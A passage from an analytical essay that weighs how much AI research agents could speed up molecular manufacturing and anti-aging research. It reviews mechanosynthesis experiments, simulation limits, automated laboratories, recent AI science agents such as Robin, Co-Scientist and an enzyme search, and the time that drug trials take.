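This last objection is his best. His argument about fingers addressed a design that Drexler hadn't proposed, and his argument about water persuaded few people. In a 2004 letter reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that no scientist he had heard of would endorse the water argument, though he was not neutral. But the number of reactions on the list matters a great deal, because a factory that could perform only three would make very few products. Only laboratory work can establish that number.

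### What the reviewers could not settle

At the request of Congress, a committee of the US National Research Council examined molecular manufacturing. In its 2006 report, *A Matter of Size*, the committee found no specific error in Drexler's calculations but didn't accept them as a forecast. To make large objects, the machines would have to run very fast, make very few errors and waste almost no energy, and the committee thought nobody could yet predict how close real machines would come to this.

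Errors are a serious problem because they accumulate. If each step in building a structure succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, a structure that takes 10,000 steps will come out perfect about once in 22,000 attempts. Even with one error in a million billion steps, a kilogram of carbon placed atom by atom would contain about 50 billion errors. Living things and ordinary factories cope by discarding bad parts before building them into larger ones, and Drexler planned to include spare components so that a machine could survive some failures.

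The committee also noted that showing a structure would be stable doesn't show how to build it. Many of the proposed structures could be made only with tools that didn't exist. The committee compared Drexler's work to that of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who published an analysis of space travel by rocket in 1903. Tsiolkovsky was right, but engineers spent decades developing rockets before the first satellite reached orbit in 1957.

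By 2015 the experts still hadn't agreed. Open Philanthropy interviewed five people and found that they generally thought some form of atomically precise manufacturing was possible in principle. They disagreed about which form:

- Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, thought it would work with only a limited range of materials.
- Richard Jones, a physicist then at the University of Sheffield, doubted that soft, biological machines could be used to build hard ones, but couldn't rule it out.
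- Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, thought a version powerful enough to change society might take only a decade, given enough money and an agreed plan.

Nick Beckstead, who wrote the report, had worked with Drexler and relied heavily on Drexler's perspective because so few other people had studied the subject.

Drexler and Jones also disagreed about why progress had been slow, which matters for premise 4 of the argument for machine researchers. Drexler blamed the lack of agreement about whether the goal was possible and how to reach it, while Jones mainly blamed the difficulty of the science. A large group of researchers that could compare every proposed route might make a big difference if Drexler was right, but would soon be waiting for laboratory results if Jones was.

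### Moving single atoms in 2025 and 2026

Scientists have been able to move single atoms since 1989, when researchers at IBM spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. They used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which holds a sharp needle so close to a surface that a small electric current crosses the gap. As the needle moves, changes in the current reveal the shape of the surface. The needle can also push or pull atoms.

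The xenon atoms were only weakly attached to the metal beneath them and stayed in place because the surface was extremely cold. Molecular manufacturing needs strong chemical bonds. In the 1990s researchers at the University of Illinois learned to remove chosen hydrogen atoms from silicon, and in 2004 Australian scientists used a similar method to put single phosphorus atoms into a silicon crystal. Both techniques can make useful devices, but *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) still described the field as early-stage and mostly confined to specialised uses.

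A long-standing difficulty is that the end of the needle has an atomic structure too, and experimenters can't easily see or control it. CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, tries to avoid this by reversing the usual arrangement. Barrera and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, used the method to remove single hydrogen atoms, in these steps:

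1. They scatter tall tool molecules thinly over a silicon surface. Each one ends in a pair of carbon atoms with an iodine atom as a cap.
2. Above the surface they hold a silicon chip with a flat tip covered in hydrogen.
3. They take the iodine off one molecule, which leaves its carbon atoms ready to react.
4. They line the molecule up with a chosen hydrogen atom on the chip, then close the gap until the two react.
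5. When they pull the surfaces apart, the hydrogen comes away with the molecule.

The tool molecules also act as microscope needles. Each images the chip's tip as it passes, so the experimenters can see where they are working and avoid molecules that have landed badly. They build on an area a little over five nanometres wide, about one fifteen-thousandth of the width of a human hair.

In May 2026 the company reported adding material as well as removing it. Kirby (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, describes placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on silicon and attaching more pairs to them. The bonds are strong and were formed by positioning the reactants, without water or enzymes. *Mechanosynthesis*, a commentary concerned with molecular repair, argues that this work begins to answer the question Drexler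 and Smalley disputed.

Mechanosynthesis works for at least a few reactions, contrary to Smalley's strongest claims, but his worry about unwanted reactions was reasonable. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), the same tool can either leave its two carbon atoms on the silicon or pull a silicon atom away, and the experimenters have to control which happens. The number of reactions that work is growing but still small.

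The results also need more checking. They come from one company, and a June conference abstract by Thanabalasingam, Barrera and colleagues (2026) listed the hydrogen paper as still submitted for peer review.

None of this comes close to manufacturing. Even at a generous one pair of carbon atoms per minute, a microscope would take about 50 billion billion years to build a kilogram. Each of Drexler's devices would work 60 million times as fast, and his factory would have millions of billions of them.

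### A softer route through DNA and proteins

Other scientists let molecules assemble themselves. In DNA origami, which Paul Rothemund introduced in 2006, about 200 short strands of DNA fold one long strand into a planned shape. A single test tube can produce billions of copies, so the method avoids the microscope's low output. But the shapes are soft and position attached molecules only to within several nanometres, while Drexler's factory would need to position them to within a tenth of a nanometre.

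Drexler preferred to start with biological molecules. Open Philanthropy describes his idea for a kind of 3D printer, made of these molecules, that would work in liquid. Light would control its motors, which would move the printing head in steps of about a nanometre. The head would uncover reactive spots on a surface, and building blocks drifting in the liquid would attach there. Heat would shake the printer too much for it to place small molecules accurately, but it might make the parts for a stiffer machine. Jones doubted this transition from soft to hard machines.

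AI has already helped with this route more than with the microscopes. In 1981 Drexler suggested designing new proteins as a first step towards molecular machinery, when nobody could do it reliably. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for making protein design practical. In 2023 his group reported that RFdiffusion, an AI program that generates new protein structures, had produced proteins that attached to their intended targets in about 19 percent of laboratory tests. Earlier methods often needed thousands of candidates to find one that worked.

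Such a program can save a laboratory much of its testing, and machine researchers could extend that gain. But most of the work so far is for medicine, and attaching to a target is much easier for a protein than working as part of a machine. To carry out a planned sequence of building steps, proteins would also need moving parts, a source of energy and a way to receive instructions.

### Designing before the tools exist

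Drexler argued in *Engines of Creation* that engineers could design and simulate an assembler's products before assemblers existed, so that production could begin soon after they arrived. He called this "design ahead".

Machine researchers are well suited to research on molecular manufacturing. They could design tool molecules, work out how chemists might make them, and simulate thousands of possible reactions. They could also check existing proposals for mistakes. For example, a typing error in a unit makes the printed edition of *Nanosystems* overstate the strength of its proposed materials a billionfold. The Foresight Institute expects that engineering AI could design products for molecular factories thousands of times faster than human teams.

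Some of the design work already exists. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* describes a factory made of many small fabricators, including its power supply and its protection against radiation damage. According to the paper, it already appears possible to design such a factory and many of its products in advance, and the factory might follow quite soon after the first working fabricator. If so, design ahead could greatly shorten the last stage of development, but it would do much less to shorten the stage that leads to the first fabricator.

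Calculation can get far ahead of laboratory work. In a 2008 study, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle designed a set of nine molecular tools that could, in theory, build diamond and make more tools like themselves. They worked out 65 reaction sequences and examined 354 ways these might go wrong. The calculations took about 102,000 hours on a one-gigahertz processor, so 5,000 of them could finish the work in less than a day.

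Two of the three main tools proposed in 2008 would remove hydrogen and place pairs of carbon atoms. CBN, whose researchers include Merkle, reported similar operations 17 and 18 years later, using different molecules and silicon instead of diamond. Faster calculation in 2008 would have done very little to shorten that wait.

Money might have shortened the work more than machine researchers would have. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* says the field gets relatively little investment. *Practical Molecular Nanotechnology Tools Proven to Precisely Move Hundreds of Carbon Dimers* traces CBN's project to a secretive start-up called Nanofactory, which hired its second employee in 2009, although this history relies on an AI-written summary. If the date is right, the first published results came after more than 15 years of work. In 2015, Open Philanthropy reported that no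 focused effort existed. The people it interviewed thought a sudden advance was very unlikely to surprise close observers unless someone developed the technology in secret.

Past forecasts are another reason for caution. In 2004 Freitas and Merkle wrote in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that one to two decades was a plausible time for developing an assembler, while most estimates ran from one to four decades. Their two decades have passed. So have Drexler and Phoenix's ten years from 2015, but they had assumed a large, coordinated programme, which never happened.

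### How much laboratory time would be left?

Engineers would have to make the first tools with today's equipment, then use those tools to make slightly better ones, and so on. Each generation would have to work well enough to build the next, and unexpected faults could change the plan.

To see how much time machine researchers might save, suppose a laboratory needs 200 rounds of experiments to reach the first fabricator, each round takes six weeks, and each depends on the one before.

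| What the machines improve | Rounds | Weeks per round | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the thinking between rounds | 200 | 6 | 23 years |
| They also choose experiments better | 50 | 6 | Under 6 years |
| They also automate the laboratory | 50 | 1 | Under 1 year |

The range is wide because nobody knows how many of the rounds good planning could remove. People who expect a large speedup think planning could remove most of them. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, accepts that AI systems would need some time for physical tests, but cites the book's estimate that they could think at least 10,000 times faster than people. A mind that fast could use each six-week wait to study the last result and prepare for every likely outcome of the next one.

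A laboratory could also buy more microscopes. With a hundred, researchers could test a hundred tool molecules at once and find a good one sooner. The extra microscopes would help less if the next generation of tools depended on a single difficult step. A field this small also could not immediately use thousands of new researchers, for the same reasons that limit any sudden expansion.

### Where simulation runs out

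More accurate simulations could replace some of these experiments. Physicists know the equations that govern electrons and atoms, but solving them exactly is impractical for all but small molecules. The computing time for one widely trusted approximation grows with roughly the seventh power of a molecule's size, so 5,000 times as much computing would let a researcher handle a molecule only about 3.4 times as large.

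Cheaper methods can handle more atoms but make larger errors, and small errors in energy can cause large errors in speed. The rate of a reaction is roughly proportional to

e<sup>−*E*/*kT*</sup>

where *E* is the energy barrier that the atoms must cross, *T* is the temperature and *k* is a constant of nature. At room temperature, an error of one kilocalorie per mole in the barrier, which chemists consider good accuracy, changes the predicted rate about fivefold. An error of five kilocalories per mole changes it more than 4,000-fold. For a factory that must almost never make a mistake, this could decide whether a design works.

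Simulating motion is slow for a different reason. Programs usually advance the atoms by about a femtosecond, or a millionth of a billionth of a second, at a time. Each operation of one of Drexler's devices would take up to a microsecond, so simulating it would take up to a billion steps. Observing an error that happened once in a billion operations would require simulating about a billion of them. Even if a chip could simulate one operation a day, 5,000 chips would need more than 500 years to simulate that many.

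Researchers have ways around this. They can calculate the rate of a rare error from its energy barrier without waiting for it to happen, although that brings back the problem of accuracy. They can also train neural networks on precise calculations for small groups of atoms, then use the networks to simulate much larger groups quickly. The networks are less reliable when atoms behave unlike the training examples, as they might in a new kind of machine.

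Engineers can sometimes choose designs that are easier to predict. A stiff part with a large safety margin may work even if the calculation is somewhat wrong, and Drexler favours such parts in his plans. The reactions that join the parts allow much less room for error. Simulation also can't easily reveal common laboratory problems, such as dirt on a surface or a tool molecule that has landed on its side.

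### What automated laboratories have achieved

Robots can shorten the rounds of experiments that simulation can't replace. In 2020 chemists at the University of Liverpool reported that a mobile robot had carried out 688 experiments in eight days, stopping mainly to recharge. A program chose each batch of experiments based on the results so far. The robot found mixtures six times as good as the starting ones at using light to produce hydrogen from water.

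This is evidence that working around the clock helps, but the robot was adjusting the ingredients of a mixture people already knew was useful. Making something new is harder to automate, partly because someone has to determine what the robot has made.

A dispute over the A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, shows why. In 2023 its team reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Software chose the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and AI programs interpreted X-ray measurements of the products. At that rate, the lab would make nearly 900 new compounds a year.

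Other chemists, including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, then examined the measurements and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They thought about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which different elements shared the same positions, not the ordered compounds the software had predicted. The Berkeley team defended the work as a demonstration of what an automated laboratory can do, and it did show that robots can prepare samples quickly. But the value of those samples depended on identifying them correctly, and machine researchers might have to improve that step before a faster robot was worth having.

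The same caution applies to claims about whole research departments. In 2024 an economics student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that scientists at a large company had discovered 44 percent more materials after they began using AI. The paper attracted wide attention as evidence that AI speeds up physical science. In May 2025 the university said it had no confidence in the data or the findings.

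Software can also operate the microscopes that move atoms. In 2022 researchers at Aalto University in Finland trained a program to move silver atoms on a silver surface, and it arranged 42 of them into a planned pattern on its own. As the 2006 review had noted, metal atoms on smooth metal are the easy case because they form no strong bonds that have to be broken. A program for the kind of work CBN does would have to recognise damaged sites, choose suitable tool molecules and control which reaction takes place. It would at least free experimenters from guiding each step by hand, and it could work at night.

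### Would molecular computers make more researchers?

If molecular manufacturing did arrive, it could supply the machines with better hardware, which would complete the loop described in the Foresight Institute's 1987 briefing.

The proposed computers would be partly mechanical. In *Nanosystems*, Drexler described tiny sliding rods that block or release one another and whose positions represent ones and zeros. In 2018 Merkle, Freitas and colleagues published a simpler design that uses only rigid links and rotating joints. They showed these two parts are enough to build a general-purpose computer, and their simulations suggested a molecular version would use far less energy than electronics. Nobody has built a molecular version of either design.

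By Drexler's figures, a brain-scale machine that performed 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second would need about a tenth of a watt. An H100 needs up to 700 watts for a similar number of operations, though the operations are not quite equivalent. Drexler also lists a compact system that would draw about 100 kilowatts and perform 10<sup>21</sup> instructions per second, enough for a million brain-scale machines by the same estimate. His plans include a way to remove 100 kilowatts of heat from a cubic centimetre of machinery.

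His logic gates would each waste less than 10<sup>−21</sup> joules per switch. Erasing a bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, so the gates would have to avoid erasing information at most steps. Physicists accept that this is possible in principle, but it makes the computer harder to design.

Most of any large saving on machine researchers would have to come from producing computers more cheaply, because electricity is a small part of the cost. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run an H100 at full power for a year costs about $600, while renting one for a year costs $26,000. If a factory could make another factory in under three hours, as Drexler calculated, one kilogram of factories could grow to a thousand tonnes in about two and a half days, given enough raw material, power and space. The price of computers might then fall much further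 than it has with ordinary chips.

Computers built by molecular manufacturing could run many more machine researchers and some of the simulations that are now too slow. But they could not help make the first molecular tools, because a molecular factory would have to be working before it could build these computers. Chipmakers will have to supply the hardware for that earlier stage.

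## Could machine researchers find treatments for aging sooner?

Aging research has an advantage over molecular manufacturing because scientists have already altered aging enough to make animals live longer. Machine researchers would have to find treatments that do much more than the existing ones and that work in people.

### What is left to discover

Most biologists think aging has many causes. An influential 2013 review by Carlos López-Otín and colleagues listed nine "hallmarks of aging", and a second edition in 2023 listed twelve. A hallmark must appear as animals get older, making it worse in experiments must speed up aging, and treating it must slow or reverse aging. The list includes damaged DNA, shortened telomeres (the caps that protect chromosomes), errors in the chemical marks that switch genes on and off, chronic inflammation, and senescent cells, which have stopped dividing but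 stay in the body and harm nearby cells.

Mice usually live for two to three years, and researchers have lengthened their lives in several ways:

| What researchers changed | How | Gain in median lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| Response to nutrients | The drug rapamycin | Up to 26 percent |
| Response to nutrients and growth signals | Rapamycin with the cancer drug trametinib | About 30 percent |
| Senescent cells | A genetic switch that kills them | About 25 percent |
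| Inflammation | An antibody against the signal interleukin-11 | 22 to 25 percent |
| Telomeres | Gene therapy at one year old | 24 percent |
| Chemical marks on DNA | Gene therapy at 124 weeks old | About 7 percent |
| Growth hormone | A mutation present from birth | About 50 percent or more |

Some of these gains look larger or smaller depending on how researchers present them. The 124-week-old mice in the sixth row lived about 18 more weeks with treatment and about nine without it. The treatment doubled their remaining lifespan but increased their total lifespan by only about 7 percent. Laboratory mice die mostly of cancer, so a drug that only slows tumours can look like a treatment for aging.

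In all these experiments the treated mice still grew old and died. Repairing one kind of damage leaves the others, so many researchers want to combine treatments. The gains from rapamycin and trametinib roughly added up when mice received both. Suppose scientists had 20 treatments that each helped a little. There are 1,140 ways to choose three of them, and testing each combination on 100 mice would take 114,000 mice. A laboratory with enough cages could run all the tests in the same three years. But if each experiment depended on the results of the last, ten rounds would take 30 years, no matter how quickly researchers planned the next one.

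### Finding new uses for old drugs

Machines have most clearly sped up the reading part of biology, and the medical literature contains many connections that no one has noticed. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of dabrafenib, a cancer drug. Scientists understood how it acts on cells by 2010, but took another ten years to discover that the same action can protect hearing. They found this by screening many drugs, though someone could in principle have worked it out from published papers.

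Robin is a system of AI agents built at the research organisation FutureHouse to find such connections. Its first task was dry macular degeneration, an age-related eye disease that is a leading cause of blindness. The work went like this:

1. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten ways the disease might cause harm. It chose to look for drugs that help support cells in the retina swallow waste.
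2. It reviewed about 400 papers on that process and ranked 30 candidate drugs.
3. People tested the top five in cultured cells. One of them, Y-27632, increased the swallowing.
4. Robin analysed the results, suggested measuring which genes the drug switched on, and proposed more candidates.
5. People tested ten of those. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

Ripasudil increased the swallowing 7.5-fold in Robin's analysis and 1.75-fold in a human scientist's analysis of the same data. Both results support the drug, but the difference is large enough to change how promising it looks.

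People did all the laboratory work. They also turned Robin's outlines into usable procedures, replaced the test material it had suggested with beads that were easier to get, and wrote detailed instructions for its data analysis. After the cells filled the dish, they had to grow for seven more days before the test, which took about four hours. A faster version of Robin would still have had to wait for the laboratory work.

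Google's Co-Scientist uses several kinds of agents to propose, criticise and rank ideas. Its paper appeared in *Nature* in May 2026, along with Robin's. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) had it search 2,300 approved drugs for new uses against 34 types of cancer. Cancer specialists picked five drugs from 30 of its top suggestions for acute myeloid leukemia, and three of the five slowed the growth of leukemia cells. One of those three had already shown limited benefit in a trial on patients with advanced disease.

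The researchers asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukemia. Experts selected three, and one of them, KIRA6, had a clear effect. It was 18 times as potent against one line of leukemia cells as against a line of non-leukemia cells. But two other leukemia lines were harder to kill than the non-leukemia cells, so a dose that worked on them might do more harm than good. For liver fibrosis, a scarring disease, experts chose three targets, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in miniature livers grown in the laboratory.

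Co-Scientist's most striking result came from microbiology. A team at Imperial College London had discovered, but not yet published, how certain pieces of DNA, which can carry antibiotic resistance, spread between species of bacteria. Co-Scientist took two days to propose the same explanation, that the pieces of DNA use tails from many different viruses. It had a strong clue, because the team had published a paper in 2023 showing that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. The two days also didn't include the experiments the team had done to show that the explanation was right.

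It is hard to tell how much such ideas would improve with more computing. Gottweis and colleagues found that the ratings of Co-Scientist's ideas kept rising the longer it ran, but Co-Scientist produced those ratings itself. When human experts ranked the outputs of four AI systems from 1 to 4 on 11 research problems, Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, compared with the 2.5 expected from random ranking.

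*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) suggests describing results like these modestly, as candidates that the system generated with expert guidance and that worked in cell tests. That is useful progress and could save a laboratory months of searching, but it is far from the "novel treatment" that the summary of Robin's paper claims.

### What 37,000 agents did

Other systems mostly analyse data that already exist. *Biomni*, by Huang, Zhang and colleagues, describes a general-purpose agent for biomedical research, and a version of the paper appeared in *Science* in July 2026. At launch the agent could use 68 databases, 108 software packages and 82 other tools, according to Refractor's *First 'co-scientist' agent set to rapidly accelerate biomedical discoveries*. Its jobs included analysing 227 nights of sleep recordings and processing more than 336,000 measurements of gene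 activity in single cells, according to Scripps AI Enablement.

Technology Networks reports that more than 10,000 laboratories already use a prototype. This is good evidence that biologists find it helpful, but it doesn't measure how many discoveries they make. The prototype still can't do most physical experiments, according to epocrates, and its makers warn that a scientist has to check its work because it can make plausible errors.

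The system with the most agents comes from James Zou's laboratory at Stanford. *The Virtual Biotech*, a February 2026 preprint, describes a "Chief Scientific Officer" agent that assigns work to specialists in genetics, chemistry and clinical data. More than 37,000 agents recorded the outcomes of 55,984 clinical trials so that the system could look for genetic features shared by the targets of successful drugs.

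The project's 37,000 AI agents worked more like careful readers than scientists, handling about one and a half trials each. But their subject is important, because companies waste a great deal of time testing drugs that fail in people. A reliable pattern in past successes would help machine researchers choose better targets. VentureBeat's *Stanford is running 37,000 AI agents as a virtual biotech* adds that Merck independently confirmed one of the drug designs. If that means Merck tested the design in a laboratory, it is stronger evidence than any pattern in old trials.

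### The enzyme search

In September 2026, Anthropic announced a discovery that more closely resembles the work of a thousand tireless researchers. Its scientists told agents to search public DNA databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA and that biologists use in many laboratory tools. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the agents surveyed 1.9 billion groups of related proteins.

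The preprint describes 949 agent sessions, which took 21.5 hours and used 215.6 million tokens (Infobae, *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus*, 2026). The agents collected more than 200,000 of the enzymes and narrowed about 3,500 candidate systems to 20 (Goel, *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, 2026). One agent found a row of evenly spaced repeats near an enzyme's gene in the DNA of a virus that infects bacteria. CRISPR has a similar row of repeats. Anthropic named the new system ART.

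The search amounts to about 430 days of work if a researcher's day equals 500,000 tokens, the middle estimate used by Chan and colleagues. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports Anthropic's claim that the search would take an expert weeks or even months. If it would take three months, or about 60 working days, counting tokens overstates the agents' contribution roughly sevenfold. Getting the result in a day instead of three months is still a large gain.

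Giving the models more software didn't always help. When Anthropic pasted the DNA directly into the question, its four most capable models spotted the repeats at least 90 percent of the time. When it gave them the same DNA in files, with tools for analysing it, one model's success rate fell to 32 percent. In 39 percent of those attempts, Infobae reports, the model never looked at a stretch of DNA long enough to contain more than one repeat.

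People did all the experiments. They first found many short RNA molecules from the repeats in data from a 2022 study of an infected bacterium. Then they put the repeats into the common laboratory bacterium *E. coli* and found short RNAs again, according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*. They haven't shown that the enzyme works or what the system does, so ART is only a little further along than CRISPR was when biologists first noticed its repeats.

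### Had someone already found it?

Other scientists published the enzyme in 2021, so Anthropic's claim is about the repeats and a partner gene next to them. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes that claim. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude, and that he says the new finding matches its work.

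Mestre says he first found the enzymes in 2022. He also says his group identified the related RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement, using the same 2022 data as Anthropic. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports that he had uploaded drafts of his thesis and a manuscript about the enzymes. He worries that Anthropic used them to train later models. Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists can't see them, and that it knows of no earlier published description of ART.

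The agent probably did notice the pattern on its own. The session's records show it examining the raw DNA and remarking on the repeats, and Yoon and colleagues traced those remarks to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. These findings don't completely rule out that something in the model's training made it more likely to focus on this enzyme, and outsiders can't inspect the training data to check.

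If the agents worked independently, they found in a day much of what a specialist group had found over several years, although Mestre's group presumably also had other work to do. If his drafts helped them, the search is much weaker evidence of what machines can discover. In either case, Mestre is ending his projects that use Claude. Other scientists may become more careful about what they show to AI models, which would leave machine researchers with less unpublished data to learn from.

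### Redesigned proteins that make cells young

Machines can also design new molecules for laboratories to test. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had designed small proteins that attach to chosen targets, as many drugs do. In one version of the test, the models could use up to 12,500 hours of H100 time within 48 hours, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. That equals about 260 chips running nonstop, and would cost about $37,500 at $3 per chip-hour. Laboratory tests confirmed 354 of the 1,320 designs, or about 27 percent, with at least one success on 14 of 15 targets, according to Enterprise DNA (2026). The typical success rate in such work is 10 to 15 percent.

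The most relevant design project for aging began with the Yamanaka factors, four proteins that can turn an adult cell back into a stem cell that can become any type of cell. The factors usually convert fewer than one cell in a thousand, and the process can take three weeks or more. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025) describes how the company and Retro Biosciences, a start-up that works on aging, redesigned two of the four with GPT-4b micro, a small language model trained mostly on protein sequences.

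The two proteins have about 10<sup>1000</sup> possible variants, so nobody could test more than a tiny fraction. Earlier researchers mostly changed a few amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) at a time. The model's versions of the first protein, SOX2, differed from the natural one by more than 100 amino acids on average, yet over 30 percent of them worked better. Nearly half of its versions of the second, KLF4, beat the best mixtures from the first round.

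With the best new versions of both proteins, markers of stem cells appeared at more than 50 times the level that the natural proteins produced. This figure measures how well the proteins push cells towards becoming stem cells, not how much younger the cells became or whether anything lived longer. The baseline was also low, because the natural proteins had produced no detectable late markers by day ten. If a marker appears in one cell in a thousand, for example, a 50-fold increase brings it to only one in twenty.

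OpenAI and Retro also ran a test of the proteins that was more relevant to aging. They damaged the DNA of human skin cells with a chemotherapy drug and measured how much damage remained. Cells given one of the new mixtures had less than cells given the natural factors. The *p*-value was 0.04, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 4 percent of the time. Because the damage came from a drug rather than decades of life, this is only weak evidence of rejuvenation.

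The companies repeated the main result with another type of cell, taken from three donors over 50, and with another way of delivering the proteins. The new stem cells had normal chromosomes and could develop into the body's main types of tissue. OpenAI reported no tests in living animals and disclosed that its chief executive, Sam Altman, is an investor in Retro.

Better reprogramming could help doctors grow replacement tissue, but using it to make an old body younger is riskier. Mice whose cells keep making the Yamanaka factors develop tumours, so researchers try to reprogram cells only partway. Proteins that turn cells into stem cells more effectively might make it harder to stop in time. In January 2026, Life Biosciences said that American regulators had cleared the first human trial of partial reprogramming, in people with damaged optic nerves. The treatment uses three of the natural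 factors, not the redesigned proteins.

### Could 50 years of biology fit into five?

Amodei's 2024 forecast of 50 to 100 years of biology in 5 to 10 assumes AI far more capable than today's agents, so their results can't refute it. But they do show which steps have already become faster:

- Reading and proposing ideas now takes hours or days. Co-Scientist needed two days for its explanation of how resistance spreads, and Anthropic's agents searched 1.9 billion groups of proteins in less than one.
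- Choosing what to test has improved by a smaller factor, from perhaps 10 or 15 successes in a hundred designs to between 20 and 50 in the best cases.
- Experiments still take as long as they did, and people still carry them out. The successes above came from cells, bacteria and miniature organs, which give results in days or weeks.

A laboratory could complete 16 three-year mouse studies one after another in 50 ordinary years, but only one in five years. The forecast can therefore hold for aging only if machine researchers replace most of these long studies or run them at the same time. They could start with mice that are already old, or use the African turquoise killifish, which lives only about half a year in captivity. They could also rely more on cells, but a cell in a dish has no immune system or blood supply and can't have a heart attack.

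Amodei says that doubling the human lifespan would be on trend, because life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, and mentions drugs that increase the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent. The trend is weak evidence, since the earlier gains came mainly from preventing early deaths, especially in childhood, and Amodei accepts that slowing aging needs different methods. Even if the 30 percent gain from rapamycin and trametinib carried over fully to people, someone who would have died at 80 would live to 104, while doubling would mean living to 160.

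Many results don't carry over from one species to another. Mice that can't respond to growth hormone live much longer than normal mice. People in Ecuador with the same defect rarely get cancer or diabetes, but they don't live noticeably longer than their relatives. Some of them die of accidents and other causes unrelated to aging, which may hide a benefit. Resveratrol, a compound found in red wine, lengthened the lives of yeast, worms and flies in some experiments but didn't lengthen the lives of normal mice in careful tests at three laboratories. Humans live about 30 times as long as mice, so our bodies may already have some of the repairs that help a mouse.

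About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. Gottweis and colleagues note that a drug that kills leukemia cells in a dish might fail for reasons such as not reaching the right part of the body in sufficient amounts, side effects, and differences between patients. Senior biomedical researchers questioned for *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) doubted that AI would greatly speed up the design and running of experiments, but found large gains in writing and publishing papers more plausible.

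Better prediction needs data that mostly don't exist. Anthropic's agents could search for enzymes because biologists had already collected billions of protein sequences, and Yoon and colleagues say such databases double in size every four years. Aging research has no similar collection. The main American programme for testing whether drugs extend the lives of mice has tried only dozens of compounds in about two decades. Building an equivalent collection for people would require following the same individuals for much of their lives, measuring them regularly and recording every treatment.

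Supporters of a large speedup can reply that much smarter machines would need less data and could identify which data to collect first. Laboratories can also test treatments on human tissue grown from stem cells, which avoids the differences between mice and people, and the redesigned proteins could make that tissue easier to produce. But this method is flawed for studying aging, because turning an old person's cells into stem cells erases many of the signs of age, so the tissue grown from them is young.

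## How long would it take to show that a treatment slows aging?

To find out whether a drug keeps old people alive, researchers have to test it in animals and then in people, because tissue grown in a dish can't show this. Leslie (2026) reports in *U.S. agency will devote $144 million to studies that slow aging* that no treatment for aging has ever passed rigorous tests and won approval.

### From mouse to pharmacy

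The table follows one drug candidate through the usual stages. The figures for human trials and review are the American trade group BIO's averages for drugs of all kinds from 2011 to 2020. The first row uses an estimate for conventional drug discovery from Insilico Medicine (2026), a company that designs drugs with AI.

| Stage | Usual time | Share that succeed | What more thinking could shorten |
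|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and designing a drug | 2.5 to 4 years | Varies widely | Most of it |
| Lifespan study in mice | About 3 years | Less than half | Very little |
| Phase I trial (safety) | 2.3 years | 52% | Planning and recruitment |
| Phase II trial (dose and early signs of benefit) | 3.6 years | 29% | Planning and the choice of patients |
| Phase III trial (large test of benefit) | 3.3 years | 58% | Planning, but not the follow-up |
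| Review by regulators | 1.3 years | 91% | Preparing and reading the application |

If each stage starts only after the previous one ends, the whole process takes 16 to 17.5 years. If a machine designed the drug instantly, the remaining stages would still take 13.5 years, so by Amdahl's law the process would be only about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast.

Better thinking could save more by preventing failures. At the success rates in the table, companies must test about 13 drugs in humans to get one approved. If machines chose targets well enough to double the Phase II success rate, companies would need to test only about six.

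The mouse stage is slow because mice have to grow old. The US Interventions Testing Program runs each lifespan study at three laboratories, using enough genetically varied mice to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent change in lifespan. Its best-known study, published in 2009, found that rapamycin lengthened the lives of mice that first received it at 600 days old, roughly equivalent to age 60 in people. The scientists had planned to start earlier but needed time to make a form of the drug that stayed stable in food. Starting with old mice can save more than a year, at least for drugs that still work at that age.

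### Counting deaths

To prove that a drug lengthens human life, researchers have to compare deaths in a treated group and a placebo group. For two groups of equal size, the number of deaths the trial needs is about

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> / (ln *h*)<sup>2</sup>

where *h* is the treated group's death rate divided by the placebo group's. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of that size.

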